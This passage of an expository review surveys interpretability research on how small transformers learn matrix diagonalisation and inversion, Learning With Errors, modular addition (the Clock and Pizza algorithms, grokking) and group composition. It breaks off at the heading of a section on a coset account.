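The pattern is evidence against the network running a Jacobi method that stops too early. Jacobi's method, a standard algorithm, builds H as a product of rotations, so H is orthogonal at every stage. Stopping too early would give an orthogonal H that does not diagonalise M, but only 3.3 per cent of the network's failures had c(H) below 1.045. The network could still run a Jacobi method and make mistakes while writing down the result.

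The power method finds eigenvectors one at a time, by multiplying a vector by the matrix repeatedly until its direction settles. Errors in eigenvectors found separately would break their orthogonality, so this candidate fits the failures better. *Learning Spectral Methods by Transformers* (2025) proves that a transformer with suitable weights can approximate the power method, but not that training produces those weights.

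Accurate eigenvalues do little to narrow the choice, because any approximate method tends to get them right before the eigenvectors. For example, in the diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 1 and 1.001, changing the two off-diagonal entries from 0 to 0.001 moves the eigenvalues by about 0.0006 but turns the eigenvectors by almost 32 degrees. Small errors have this effect whenever two eigenvalues are close together.

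### Inverting a matrix

The inverse of M is the matrix M⁻¹ whose product with M is the identity matrix I. A network's answer P can be close to M⁻¹ without being a good inverse.

Let M be the diagonal matrix diag(1, 0.01), whose inverse is diag(1, 100). Suppose a network answers diag(2, 100). The entries of the true inverse add up to 101, and the answer is off by 1, so the error is about 1 per cent. But the product of the answer with M is diag(2, 1), which differs from the identity by 1. The entries of the identity add up to 2, so this error is 50 per cent. The answer diag(1, 101) is just as far from the true inverse, but its product with M is diag(1, 1.01), which differs from the identity by only 0.5 per cent.

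This happens because PM − I = (P − M⁻¹)M, so M multiplies the network's error. How much this matters depends on the direction of the error, and the condition number limits the effect. The condition number here is 100, which is also the ratio between the two misses.

Charton tested his network on 50,000 random 5×5 matrices (not necessarily symmetric). For 89.0 per cent of them, multiplying the predicted inverse P by the original matrix M gave a result within 5 per cent of the identity. For 98.2 per cent, P was within 5 per cent of M⁻¹. About 84 per cent of the predictions that failed the first check were therefore close to the true inverse.

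The condition number of the input averaged 15.8 for successes and 640.5 for failures. Predicting success whenever it was below 62 was correct in 98.0 per cent of cases. Unlike the rule for diagonalisation, this one needs only the input, so it can be used to predict failures before running the network.

Charton calls this a complete mathematical explanation of the failures. It explains well which inputs are hard but explains little about what the network does with them, because any approximate solver would have trouble with the same matrices. By a rough calculation, even the exact inverse, rounded to the three significant digits of the network's output format, starts to fail the 5 per cent test on typical 5×5 matrices at a condition number around 100. A flawless algorithm with this output format would therefore share many of the network's failures. Standard numerical software carries about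 16 digits and loses only two or three of them at such condition numbers.

The explanation also works less well for other networks. Charton trained one to invert symmetric matrices with evenly distributed eigenvalues. About 90 per cent of these matrices had condition numbers below 39, but the network correctly inverted only 76 per cent of the full set, so it must have failed on many well-conditioned matrices.

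He was also wrong to expect networks trained on a wider range of condition numbers to do better on unfamiliar matrices. The network trained on matrices with evenly distributed eigenvalues, which had the narrowest range, did about as well on most test sets as networks trained on much wider ranges.

### Tests on unfamiliar matrices

The best evidence that networks do more than imitate their training data is that some succeed on matrices unlike those they were trained on. When the entries of a large symmetric matrix are independent and random, a histogram of its eigenvalues looks like a semicircle. Charton kept the eigenvectors but replaced the eigenvalues with values from other distributions, such as the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and occasionally produces very large values. He then tested networks on seven kinds of 5×5 matrix, three of which have only positive eigenvalues.

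| Eigenvalues in the test set | Eigenvalue task, semicircle training (%) | Eigenvalue task, Laplace training (%) | Diagonalisation, semicircle training (%) | Diagonalisation, Laplace training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semicircle | 100 | 100 | 93 | 94 |
| Uniform | 34 | 100 | 15 | 79 |
| Gaussian | 36 | 100 | 18 | 81 |
| Laplace | 39 | 100 | 18 | 78 |
| Semicircle, all made positive | 1 | 100 | 0 | 84 |
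| Laplace, all made positive | 5 | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Marchenko–Pastur (positive) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 81 |

The networks trained on Laplace matrices succeeded on every test set, including those made up of matrices they had rarely seen in training. Each eigenvalue of a Laplace matrix is equally likely to be positive or negative, so only about one 10×10 matrix in a thousand has all ten eigenvalues positive. Yet a network trained on 10×10 Laplace matrices scored 100 per cent on two of the three test sets with only positive eigenvalues, and 74 per cent on the third. Charton argues that this rules out interpolation between memorised examples, and the argument is strong for eigenvalues.

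However, the network whose failures he analysed in detail was trained on semicircle-type data. The spectral theorem holds for all symmetric matrices, but a network with that training scored zero on those with positive eigenvalues.

Such networks also failed a simpler test. Multiplying a matrix by a number multiplies its eigenvalues by the same number, so a solver that works on M should also work on 1.3M. In Charton's 2021 experiments, one network was trained to find eigenvalues on matrices whose eigenvalues followed a semicircle distribution. Its accuracy fell to 26 per cent when the spread of the entries was 10 per cent larger than in training, and to 2 per cent when it was 30 per cent larger. The network had learned to find eigenvalues accurately only for a narrow range of matrices.

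There is better evidence that the Laplace networks learned something general. Charton reports only accuracy for these tests, so it is unclear whether their wrong answers still have the right eigenvalues and column lengths. It would also be useful to know what H looks like when a semicircle network scores zero. If its columns still had length one while the eigenvalues were badly wrong, that would show directly that the network imitates the lengths.

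*An Encoder-Transformer Architecture for Recognition of the Jordan Structure of a Matrix* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a related task. The Jordan structure describes how close a matrix comes to being diagonalisable. The network was about as accurate on matrix sizes missing from the transformer's training as on those included. The paper takes this as a sign of "dimension-agnostic mathematical logic". Success on new sizes rules out memorised patterns for particular sizes, but many different algorithms would pass the same test.

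### Using condition numbers to tell algorithms apart

All approximate solvers have trouble with badly conditioned problems, but some have much more than others. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this difference to compare candidate algorithms. Their 12-layer transformer received up to 40 examples, each pairing a vector x of 20 numbers with a value y, a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights changed from one set of examples to the next, and the network had to predict y for another x.

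One candidate was gradient descent, applied here to the weights in the sum. The number of steps it needs grows in proportion to the condition number. The other was Newton's iteration, which finds the inverse of a matrix S by repeating

X → 2X − XSX.

For the number 4, starting from 0.1, the iteration gives 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499, which is close to 1/4. The relative error squares at each step, and the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the condition number.

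Fu and colleagues then raised the condition number of the data from 1 to 100. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, far more than 12 layers could carry out at one step each. This is good evidence against plain gradient descent, but it doesn't prove that the network uses Newton's iteration. Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some method of this faster type, and they note later work in which a variant of gradient descent mimics Newton's iteration.

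In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained simplified transformers, with no MLPs, to fill in a missing block of a matrix. They simplified the trained weights until each layer reduced to the same short update rule, which is related to Newton's iteration. The rule shrinks the largest singular values of the visible block more than the smallest, so the block's condition number falls from layer to layer. The rule, run by itself, reproduced the network's activations at every layer with a mean squared difference below 0.0006.

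That is much stronger evidence for an algorithm than properties that wrong answers share. But these transformers took matrix entries directly as numerical input and had only attention layers, so the result does not show how Charton's networks process their tokens.

### Near-zero accuracy in Learning With Errors

In one case a network's exact accuracy was close to zero even though it had learned the hidden structure of its task. Learning With Errors (LWE) is a problem that underlies many encryption schemes designed to withstand quantum computers. Each example consists of a vector **a** of random integers and a number

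b = **a** · **s** + e (mod q),

where **s** is a hidden vector that stays the same and e is a small random error. The network has to predict b from **a**.

*How do Small Transformer Models Learn Hard Math Tasks?* (Saxena and Lauter, ICML 2026) examined transformers trained on such equations when **s** consists of zeros and a few ones. The networks almost never predicted b exactly, yet researchers could recover **s** from them. Saxena and Lauter used probes and interventions on the activations and found that **s** was implicitly present in the positional embedding, the vectors that encode each token's position in the input. This location is plausible because **s** determines which positions of **a** count towards the sum.

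Exact accuracy is misleading here partly because of the noise e, which even someone who knew **s** could not predict. If e followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, the best possible guess for b would be exactly right only about 13 per cent of the time.

The number of possible answers matters even more. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (2026) describes a transformer for this task that outputs a point in the plane. The q possible answers are evenly spaced around a circle, and the one nearest the point is the prediction. In one experiment q is about a million, so a prediction that was off by 1 per cent of the circle would be about 10,000 answers away from the right one and would score zero, the same as a random guess. But a network could not consistently come that close without having learned a great deal about **s**.

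## Modular addition: the same answers from two algorithms

Networks trained to add two numbers modulo p usually learn to get every answer right, so researchers have no pattern of errors to study. They have instead examined the networks' internals and proposed two different accounts of how the networks work. Researchers still disagree about whether these accounts describe two algorithms or two versions of one.

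### Addition as rotation

The task is to take two integers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and find the remainder when a + b is divided by p. A clock face does this for p = 12. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the hour hand starts at 300 degrees and turns another 90, which leaves it 30 degrees past the top. If each number x corresponds to the angle 2πx/p, adding numbers means adding angles, and sums of p or more wrap around automatically.

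The numbers can go round the circle in other orders. For any *frequency* k, the number x can be placed at the angle wx, where w = 2πk/p, so that consecutive numbers are k places apart. When p is prime, every k from 1 to p − 1 gives each number its own place. The coordinates of x are then cos(wx) and sin(wx), which are Fourier components, or waves, of frequency k.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found these waves in a transformer that added modulo 113. It had one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them. According to Nanda and colleagues, it works as follows:

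1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for a few frequencies.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine the products using two trigonometric identities:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).
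   Here cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed weights, so this step is only a weighted sum.
4. The logit of c is the total of these cosines over all the frequencies.

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. One frequency would be enough if the arithmetic were exact, but the best wrong answer would score 99.8 per cent as much as the right one. A different wrong answer comes close at each frequency, so adding several frequencies widens the gap. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal strength, the right answer would score 5, and the best wrong answer, which is 16 away from it, would score about 2.6.

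### The evidence for the rotation algorithm

Nanda and colleagues offer four lines of evidence. Most of their figures come from one network, though they report broadly similar results for other depths, primes and amounts of training data.

Splitting the embedding into waves revealed substantial components at only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies, and five of those six mattered later in the network. The attention weights and the neurons' activations were periodic too.

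Next they examined the weights that lead from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. The logits could have depended on up to 113 independent directions in the activations, but ten were almost enough, one sine and one cosine for each of the five frequencies. The rest of the weight matrix was less than 0.55 per cent of its total size. If the explanation is right, the activations along these directions should follow cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and those functions explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance. A formula whose only adjustable numbers were the strengths of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in all 1.4 million logits.

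The third line of evidence is that, for 433 of the 512 neurons, products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in the neuron's activation. Each of these neurons also affected the logits only through waves of its own frequency.

This shows that the waves are present, but the network might not use them. Darade and Thorat's digit networks also contained the quotient but did not use it along the route tested. Nanda and colleagues therefore used ablation. They measured the *loss*, which is zero when the network gives the right answer a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls. The intact network's loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised it considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. Restricting the activations to the ten directions halved the loss.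 Deleting only those directions raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

The parts of the network that the explanation omits were therefore slightly reducing performance. This is strong evidence for the output formula, but weaker evidence for the multiplication in step 2, because a network can compute products of waves in more than one way.

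### Grokking and two progress measures

The network learned its training pairs early, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low for about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, before climbing to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed improvement is called grokking, and Power and colleagues first described it in 2022. It looks as if the network suddenly found a general solution, and Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to test whether it had.

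"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" defines two progress measures. The *restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the logits. It falls as the rotation algorithm forms, even while memorised answers still dominate the output. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorisation, which hardly uses those frequencies, and rises once the network depends on the algorithm.

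| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The algorithm was thus mostly in place before accuracy on new pairs jumped, which happened when the network lost its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training, because the rotation algorithm solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure, and took much longer when that pressure was weak.

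Both measures require the key frequencies, which are known only once training is over, and neither predicts when the jump will happen.

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) avoid the first drawback by measuring the share of the variation in the hidden activations that depends only on a + b, at any frequency. They trained 20 networks to add modulo 31 and examined a stretch of training that they had chosen in advance. Throughout it, every network answered all its training pairs correctly, and the training loss varied by less than 8 per cent. Meanwhile, accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to above 90 per cent, and the measure rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. The useful features formed before the network's output made full use of them: new output weights, fitted to the hidden activations using only the training pairs, reached 90 per cent accuracy on new pairs over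 3,000 updates before the network's own output weights did. Their training method moves the weights by a fixed distance however small the gradient is, so the result shows that features can improve in this way but not that they usually do.

The memorisation phase does leave an error pattern. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a small two-layer network on three-quarters of the pairs modulo 23. The network first adds the two input vectors, so it must give the same answer for (3, 8) and (8, 3). After memorising, it was right on the training pairs and on their mirror images in the test set, but failed completely on pairs that appeared in the training data in neither order. These answers alone were enough to show that it was looking pairs up. During memorisation, the network first learned pairs that appeared in the training data in both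 orders, and meanwhile its accuracy on training pairs that appeared in only one order dropped to zero.

### Why training produces waves

He and colleagues give an account of why training finds waves that solve the task. Each neuron starts with random weights, which amount to a mixture of all the frequencies. Each frequency then grows independently, and it grows faster if it is already large and if the phase of the neuron's output wave is twice that of its input wave. Small early leads compound until one frequency dominates the neuron. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery, with the starting weights as tickets. In their network of 512 neurons, each of the 11 possible frequencies came to dominate at least one neuron. Their proof covers a simplified network whose neurons square their input and whose starting weights are small.

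Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) study similar networks in *Alternating Gradient Flows*. They predict that the loss falls in steps separated by plateaus and that each step adds a new frequency, starting with those that have the largest Fourier coefficients.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that He and colleagues split the weights into waves at the outset and so assume that waves are the right thing to look for. Wang and colleagues start from the training data instead. For a fixed a, each b goes with exactly one sum, and the table that matches each b to its sum is a shift by a places. Two shifts give the same result in either order, so all the shifts have the same eigenvectors. Those eigenvectors are the waves, since shifting a wave changes only its phase. The weights at different frequencies therefore develop almost independently early in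 training. Wang and colleagues also applied the approach to XOR and found the frequencies they had predicted.

In their analysis, weight decay acts as a threshold, and a frequency that grows too slowly dies out. They tested different strengths of weight decay on networks trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, with a tenth of the training labels replaced by random numbers.

| Weight decay | What the network learned |
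|---|---|
| 0 | All training labels, including the false ones, but no test pairs |
| 0.0001 | Nearly all training labels, false ones included, and nearly all test pairs |
| 0.0005 | The rule, while ignoring the false labels |
| 0.001 | Training failed to converge |

A network can follow the general rule on new inputs and still store exceptions (second row), so high test accuracy does not mean that it has learned only the rule.

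### Averaging instead of multiplying

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues call the rotation algorithm the *Clock* and report a second one. They compared two one-layer transformers that added modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which could only add the embeddings of a and b.

Multiplying a value that depends on a by one that depends on b is easy for ordinary attention, which weights the vectors it moves by amounts that themselves depend on the input. Constant attention cannot do this. But a network that can only add the two embeddings can still find their midpoint. The points for a and b lie on the circle at angles wa and wb, and their midpoint is

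½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The second factor on the right is a direction that depends only on the sum. The first factor sets how far the midpoint is from the centre, and on which side. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network has to compute which line the midpoint is on, or nearest to. The regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

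To score an answer c, take the midpoint's extent along the direction wc/2, ignoring its sign, and subtract its extent at right angles to that direction. The result is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × (|cos(w(a + b − c)/2)| − |sin(w(a + b − c)/2)|).

For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and never more than 0.17 away from it. The two algorithms therefore have these logits at each frequency:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

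Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)), approximately.

The Pizza algorithm needs absolute values but no multiplication. ReLU neurons, a common type that passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise, can easily compute absolute values because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The extra factor is the Pizza algorithm's weakness. On a 12-hour clock face with frequency 1, the numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't be used to tell them apart, even though 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10.

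| Pair | Sum modulo 12 | Clock logit for the right answer | Pizza logit for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 5) | 8 | 1 | 0.87 |
| (2, 6) | 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 7) | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 8) | 10 | 1 | 0 |

With a prime modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, so the factor never reaches zero. Modulo 59, its smallest value is about 0.027. An exact implementation of the Pizza algorithm would still answer every pair correctly, but a network's imprecision easily obscures a signal at 3 per cent of its usual strength.

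### Telling the two networks apart

One of Zhong and colleagues' tests compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The two responses should match in a Pizza, which begins by averaging the embeddings, but they generally differ in a Clock. On a scale where 100 per cent means identical directions, the similarity was 99.37 per cent in the constant-attention network and 33.36 per cent in the other. This rules out the Clock for the first network but is weak evidence for the Pizza, because constant attention adds the embeddings together, which makes the responses match almost regardless of what the network does next.

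A better test uses the logit of the right answer, which should depend on the difference a − b in a Pizza but not in a Clock. Zhong and colleagues divided the logit's spread among pairs with the same difference by its spread among all pairs. This ratio is near 0 if the difference determines the logit and near 1 if the difference has no effect. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the other.

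They then isolated single circles by keeping only two dimensions of the embedding at a time. For each of the three main circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in the logits, while the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent. A wrong formula that shares a factor with the right one should explain about that much. In an exact Pizza, the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| averages 2/π and its square averages ½, so the best-fitting Clock formula explains (2/π)² ÷ ½, or 81 per cent. The same calculation applies to several frequencies at once, so Nanda and colleagues' 95 per cent is too high for a pure Pizza, at least in the logits.

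Isolating a circle also exposes errors that do not appear in the intact network. With a single circle, the constant-attention network was right on 32.8 per cent of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The other network's accuracy with a single circle did not depend on a − b. The error pattern therefore distinguishes the algorithms, but only after researchers have altered the network's internals. In the supposed Clock, the logits from the isolated circle also varied with a + b, which the formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the network's last step is imprecise when it has only one circle.

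### How several circles hide the errors

The three main circles in the constant-attention network had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The frequency-3 circle places two numbers nearly opposite each other when they differ by 10. The same happens at a difference of 26 for frequency 17 and 2 for frequency 44, and at 59 minus the difference in each case. At a difference of 10, the frequency-3 circle is almost useless, but the frequency-17 circle still works at 93 per cent of full strength. The network adds the logits from all the circles, so those that distinguish the answers outweigh a circle that is nearly useless at that difference.

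Zhong and colleagues give the accuracy with three circles as 91.4 per cent in one place and 99.7 per cent in another. The network's embedding contained three more circles, and with all six its accuracy was 100 per cent. The additional circles compensate for the pairs of numbers that the main circles confuse. Each has twice the frequency of a main circle, so numbers that are opposite on the main circle coincide on its partner. On the clock face, doubling the frequency puts 1 and 7 together at 60 degrees and 2 and 8 together at 120 degrees. The output weights then point to the opposite side, at 240 and 300 degrees. These are the positions of 8 and 10 on the original face, which are the correct answers for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8. The three partner circles alone gave an accuracy of only 16.7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues guess that they mattered more earlier in training, before weight decay pruned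 them.

To see when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers, varying the mix of constant and ordinary attention. Weak attention gave Pizzas and strong attention gave Clocks, with a fairly sharp transition that occurred at stronger attention in wider networks. Some networks seemed to be hybrids. This comparison covers only networks whose embeddings formed clean circles, which were 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that solved the task and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The rest arranged their numbers along lines or more complicated curves, most of which Zhong and colleagues did not explore.

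### The case for a common algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues describe both algorithms as ways of carrying out a single, more general plan, which resembles using the Chinese Remainder Theorem to recover a number from its residues.

A wave can pick out residues when its frequency divides the modulus. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 has the same value on all numbers that share a residue modulo 6. Each such class of numbers is called a coset, and a neuron that follows this wave can respond to some of the six cosets and ignore the others. The modulus 67 is prime, so no frequency divides it, and a wave of frequency 11 gives almost every number its own value. The neuron then responds to numbers that lie close together on the wave's circle, a group that McCracken and colleagues call an *approximate coset*.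 Each frequency narrows the answer to one such group, and several frequencies together leave one candidate.

They fitted single waves to first-layer neurons in many networks, including Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLPs, and the fit was good in all three types. They also proved that, for addition modulo n, a number of random frequencies proportional to log n is enough to separate the right answer from all others. By their formula, four random frequencies modulo 113 have at least a 50% chance of giving the right answer a lead equal to 10% of its score. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly with log n. Modulo 66, where exact cosets exist, networks tended to learn frequencies that produce them.

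That preference is the best evidence for the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Approximate cosets alone are much weaker evidence, because any neuron that follows a single wave responds to numbers that are close together on that wave's circle. Once the neurons are known to follow waves, it is hard to see what result could have contradicted the description. The plan is also not meant to settle how networks carry it out. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that one programmer writes with a list and another with a queue, and they accept that Clock and Pizza circuits can compute the features in very different ways. They conjecture that approximate cosets will also explain networks trained on other groups, including ones where the order of the elements matters.

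### Comparing the shapes of the activations

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the supposed Clock networks are not Clocks. They examined the inputs to the first-layer neurons, taking all the neurons of one frequency together. These inputs should form a circle in a Clock, with one point for each sum, and fill a disc in a Pizza, because the midpoints lie at varying distances from the centre.

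They downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found a disc in both, with two dimensions explaining more than 99 per cent of the variance in each. They then trained hundreds of networks of each kind and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. With both constant and ordinary attention, these pairs clustered near a = b, where a Pizza's signal is strongest. The two distributions differed detectably, but each was much further from that of an MLP that receives a and b side by side instead of added together.

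A theorem explains the shapes. If each neuron's input is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, and the two waves always have the same phase, the inputs of all such neurons together form a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, as in the side-by-side MLP. Flattening the torus in the right way produces the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard all these networks as using one family of shapes. They confirmed the shapes by counting holes with a topological method. This method is unreliable for small holes, and inspection showed that some of the discs it found at the output were rings.

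This evidence counts against a pure Clock in the published network, but it does not show that the two networks are equivalent. A layer of ReLU neurons without constant terms scales its output with its input, so if its input were exactly a disc, the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| would reappear in the logits. Zhong and colleagues found that the logits of the ordinary-attention network depended only weakly on a − b, so something must largely cancel the factor. A comparison of first-layer shapes would not reveal what cancels it, which could be constant terms, connections that bypass the neurons, or the small part of the variance that the disc leaves out.

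### What the factor predicts about wrong answers

He and colleagues show what becomes of the factor in a network that uses every frequency equally. Their analysis uses neurons that square their input, so the factor appears squared, and it splits up neatly:

cos²(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b − c)) = ½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c)).

The first term peaks at the right answer, and the others peak half as high at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the right answer, 11, scores 10.5 in suitable units, while 6 and 16 score 4.75 each and every other answer scores −1. With the unsquared factor of the Pizza formula, the false peaks would be about a third as high as the true one.

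A trained network's logits are large enough that it always gives the right answer, so the false peaks don't reduce its accuracy. But if someone added noise to a Pizza network of this kind until it began to make mistakes, its wrong answers should often be twice one of the inputs. A Clock's mistakes should not be concentrated on those values. Counting these errors might therefore distinguish the algorithms with much less analysis than Zhong and colleagues needed, although the peaks would be less distinct in networks with only a few frequencies.

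He and colleagues also found direct support for the role of absolute values. They trained a network with ReLU neurons and then swapped the ReLU for other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with |x|, x² or x⁴, which give the same output for x and −x, but fell to about 4 per cent, the level of random guessing modulo 23, with x or x³, which do not. Since ReLU(x) = ½(x + |x|), the network was evidently relying on the |x| term, as the Pizza algorithm does. But this network adds its inputs from the start and has no attention, so the experiment cannot show what a network with attention does.

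### One algorithm or two?

A very different kind of network provides some evidence that multiplication does occur. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise, to add modulo 23. The model received pictures of two letters, with A to W standing for 0 to 22, and had to draw the letter for their sum. It grokked even though they held out the mirror image of every test pair, which prevented it from succeeding by looking up the reversed pair.

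In the version with one fixed picture per letter, the attention weights and the vectors they multiplied each contained waves at the frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. The input to the next layer consisted mainly of products such as cos(wa) sin(wb), combined with the signs that the trigonometric identities require. Attention had therefore done the Clock's multiplication before the next layer's neurons acted, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found only sums at that point. Their claim that the Clock does not occur naturally may hold for the small transformers they studied but not for attention in general.

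Researchers increasingly treat Clock and Pizza as variants, though Kim and colleagues still call them distinct solutions. The answer depends largely on the level of description. Both algorithms follow the same general plan: they place the numbers on circles at several frequencies, score each answer with a cosine that peaks at the right one, and add up the scores. But they carry it out differently, since Clock multiplies coordinates while Pizza averages two points and takes absolute values, and this difference has measurable effects on isolated circles. It is less clear which procedure Zhong and colleagues' ordinary-attention network follows, because its first layer looks like a Pizza and its logits look like a Clock.

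## Combining elements of a group: two explanations of the same weights

Addition modulo p is an example of a *group*, a set in which any two elements combine to give another element. Every group has an identity, which changes nothing, and each element has an inverse that undoes it. Researchers have trained small networks to combine elements of more complicated groups, where the order of the two inputs matters. As with Clock and Pizza, the networks were nearly always right, and two teams gave different explanations of how they worked.

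### Permutations of three objects

The six permutations, or rearrangements, of three objects form a group. The product ab means "apply b, then a". Swapping objects 2 and 3, then objects 1 and 2, sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Reversing the order of the swaps sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2.

A *representation* assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. If the three objects are the corners of an equilateral triangle, each permutation is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2×2 matrix describes. A simpler representation assigns each permutation a single number, its *sign*, which is 1 if an even number of swaps produces the permutation and −1 if an odd number does. Multiplying the signs of two permutations gives the sign of their combination.

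Permutations can also be written as 3×3 matrices of zeros and ones that rearrange the entries of a vector. All six matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged, so this representation splits into a one-dimensional part, which the permutations leave unchanged, and a two-dimensional part, which is the triangle representation. This second part is *irreducible*, meaning that it does not split further, because no line in the plane stays in place under all six symmetries. The *character* of a representation gives the trace of the matrix for each group element, which is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries.

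| Permutation | Effect on the triangle | Objects left in place | Character (triangle) | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | none | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Any of the three swaps | reflection | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Either of the two cycles | rotation by a third of a turn | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The triangle's character is always one less than the number of objects left in place.

A *subgroup* is a smaller group inside a group. For example, the two permutations that leave object 3 in place, the identity and the swap of 1 and 2, form a subgroup. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element of the group gives a *coset*. If the subgroup's members are applied before the fixed element, the cosets split the six permutations into three pairs, and both permutations in a pair send object 3 to the same place. If they are applied after it, both permutations in a pair send the same object to place 3.

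### The matrix account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks combine elements by multiplying matrices. For a representation ρ, the algorithm is:

1. Turn the inputs a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, compute the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c, and use it as the logit.

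When c is the right answer, ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm becomes the Clock.

Chughtai and colleagues tested this mainly on S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. Their network had one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and separate embeddings for a and b. S₅ has seven irreducible representations, and the network seemed to use two of them, the sign and the *standard representation*. The standard representation consists of 4×4 matrices and comes from the 5×5 permutation matrices just as the triangle comes from the 3×3 ones.

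The evidence covered every stage of the network. The characters of the two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. The standard representation accounted for 93 per cent of each embedding, and the sign representation for almost all the rest. Of the 128 neurons, 119 used only the standard representation, 7 used only the sign, and 2 were always off. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from the activations almost exactly.

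Ablation results also supported this explanation. Removing the part of the activations that encoded ρ(ab) for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 from giving all 120 answers equal probability. Removing the parts that encoded ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately made no difference. Chughtai and colleagues found similar patterns in seven groups, in both plain networks and transformers.

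Their account did not explain how a layer of ReLU neurons multiplies two 4×4 matrices. They worked out the multiplication only for one-dimensional representations, where the matrices are single numbers. In the neurons that used the standard representation, ρ(ab) accounted for 11.3 per cent of the variance, while ρ(a) and ρ(b) accounted for 77 per cent.

### The coset account

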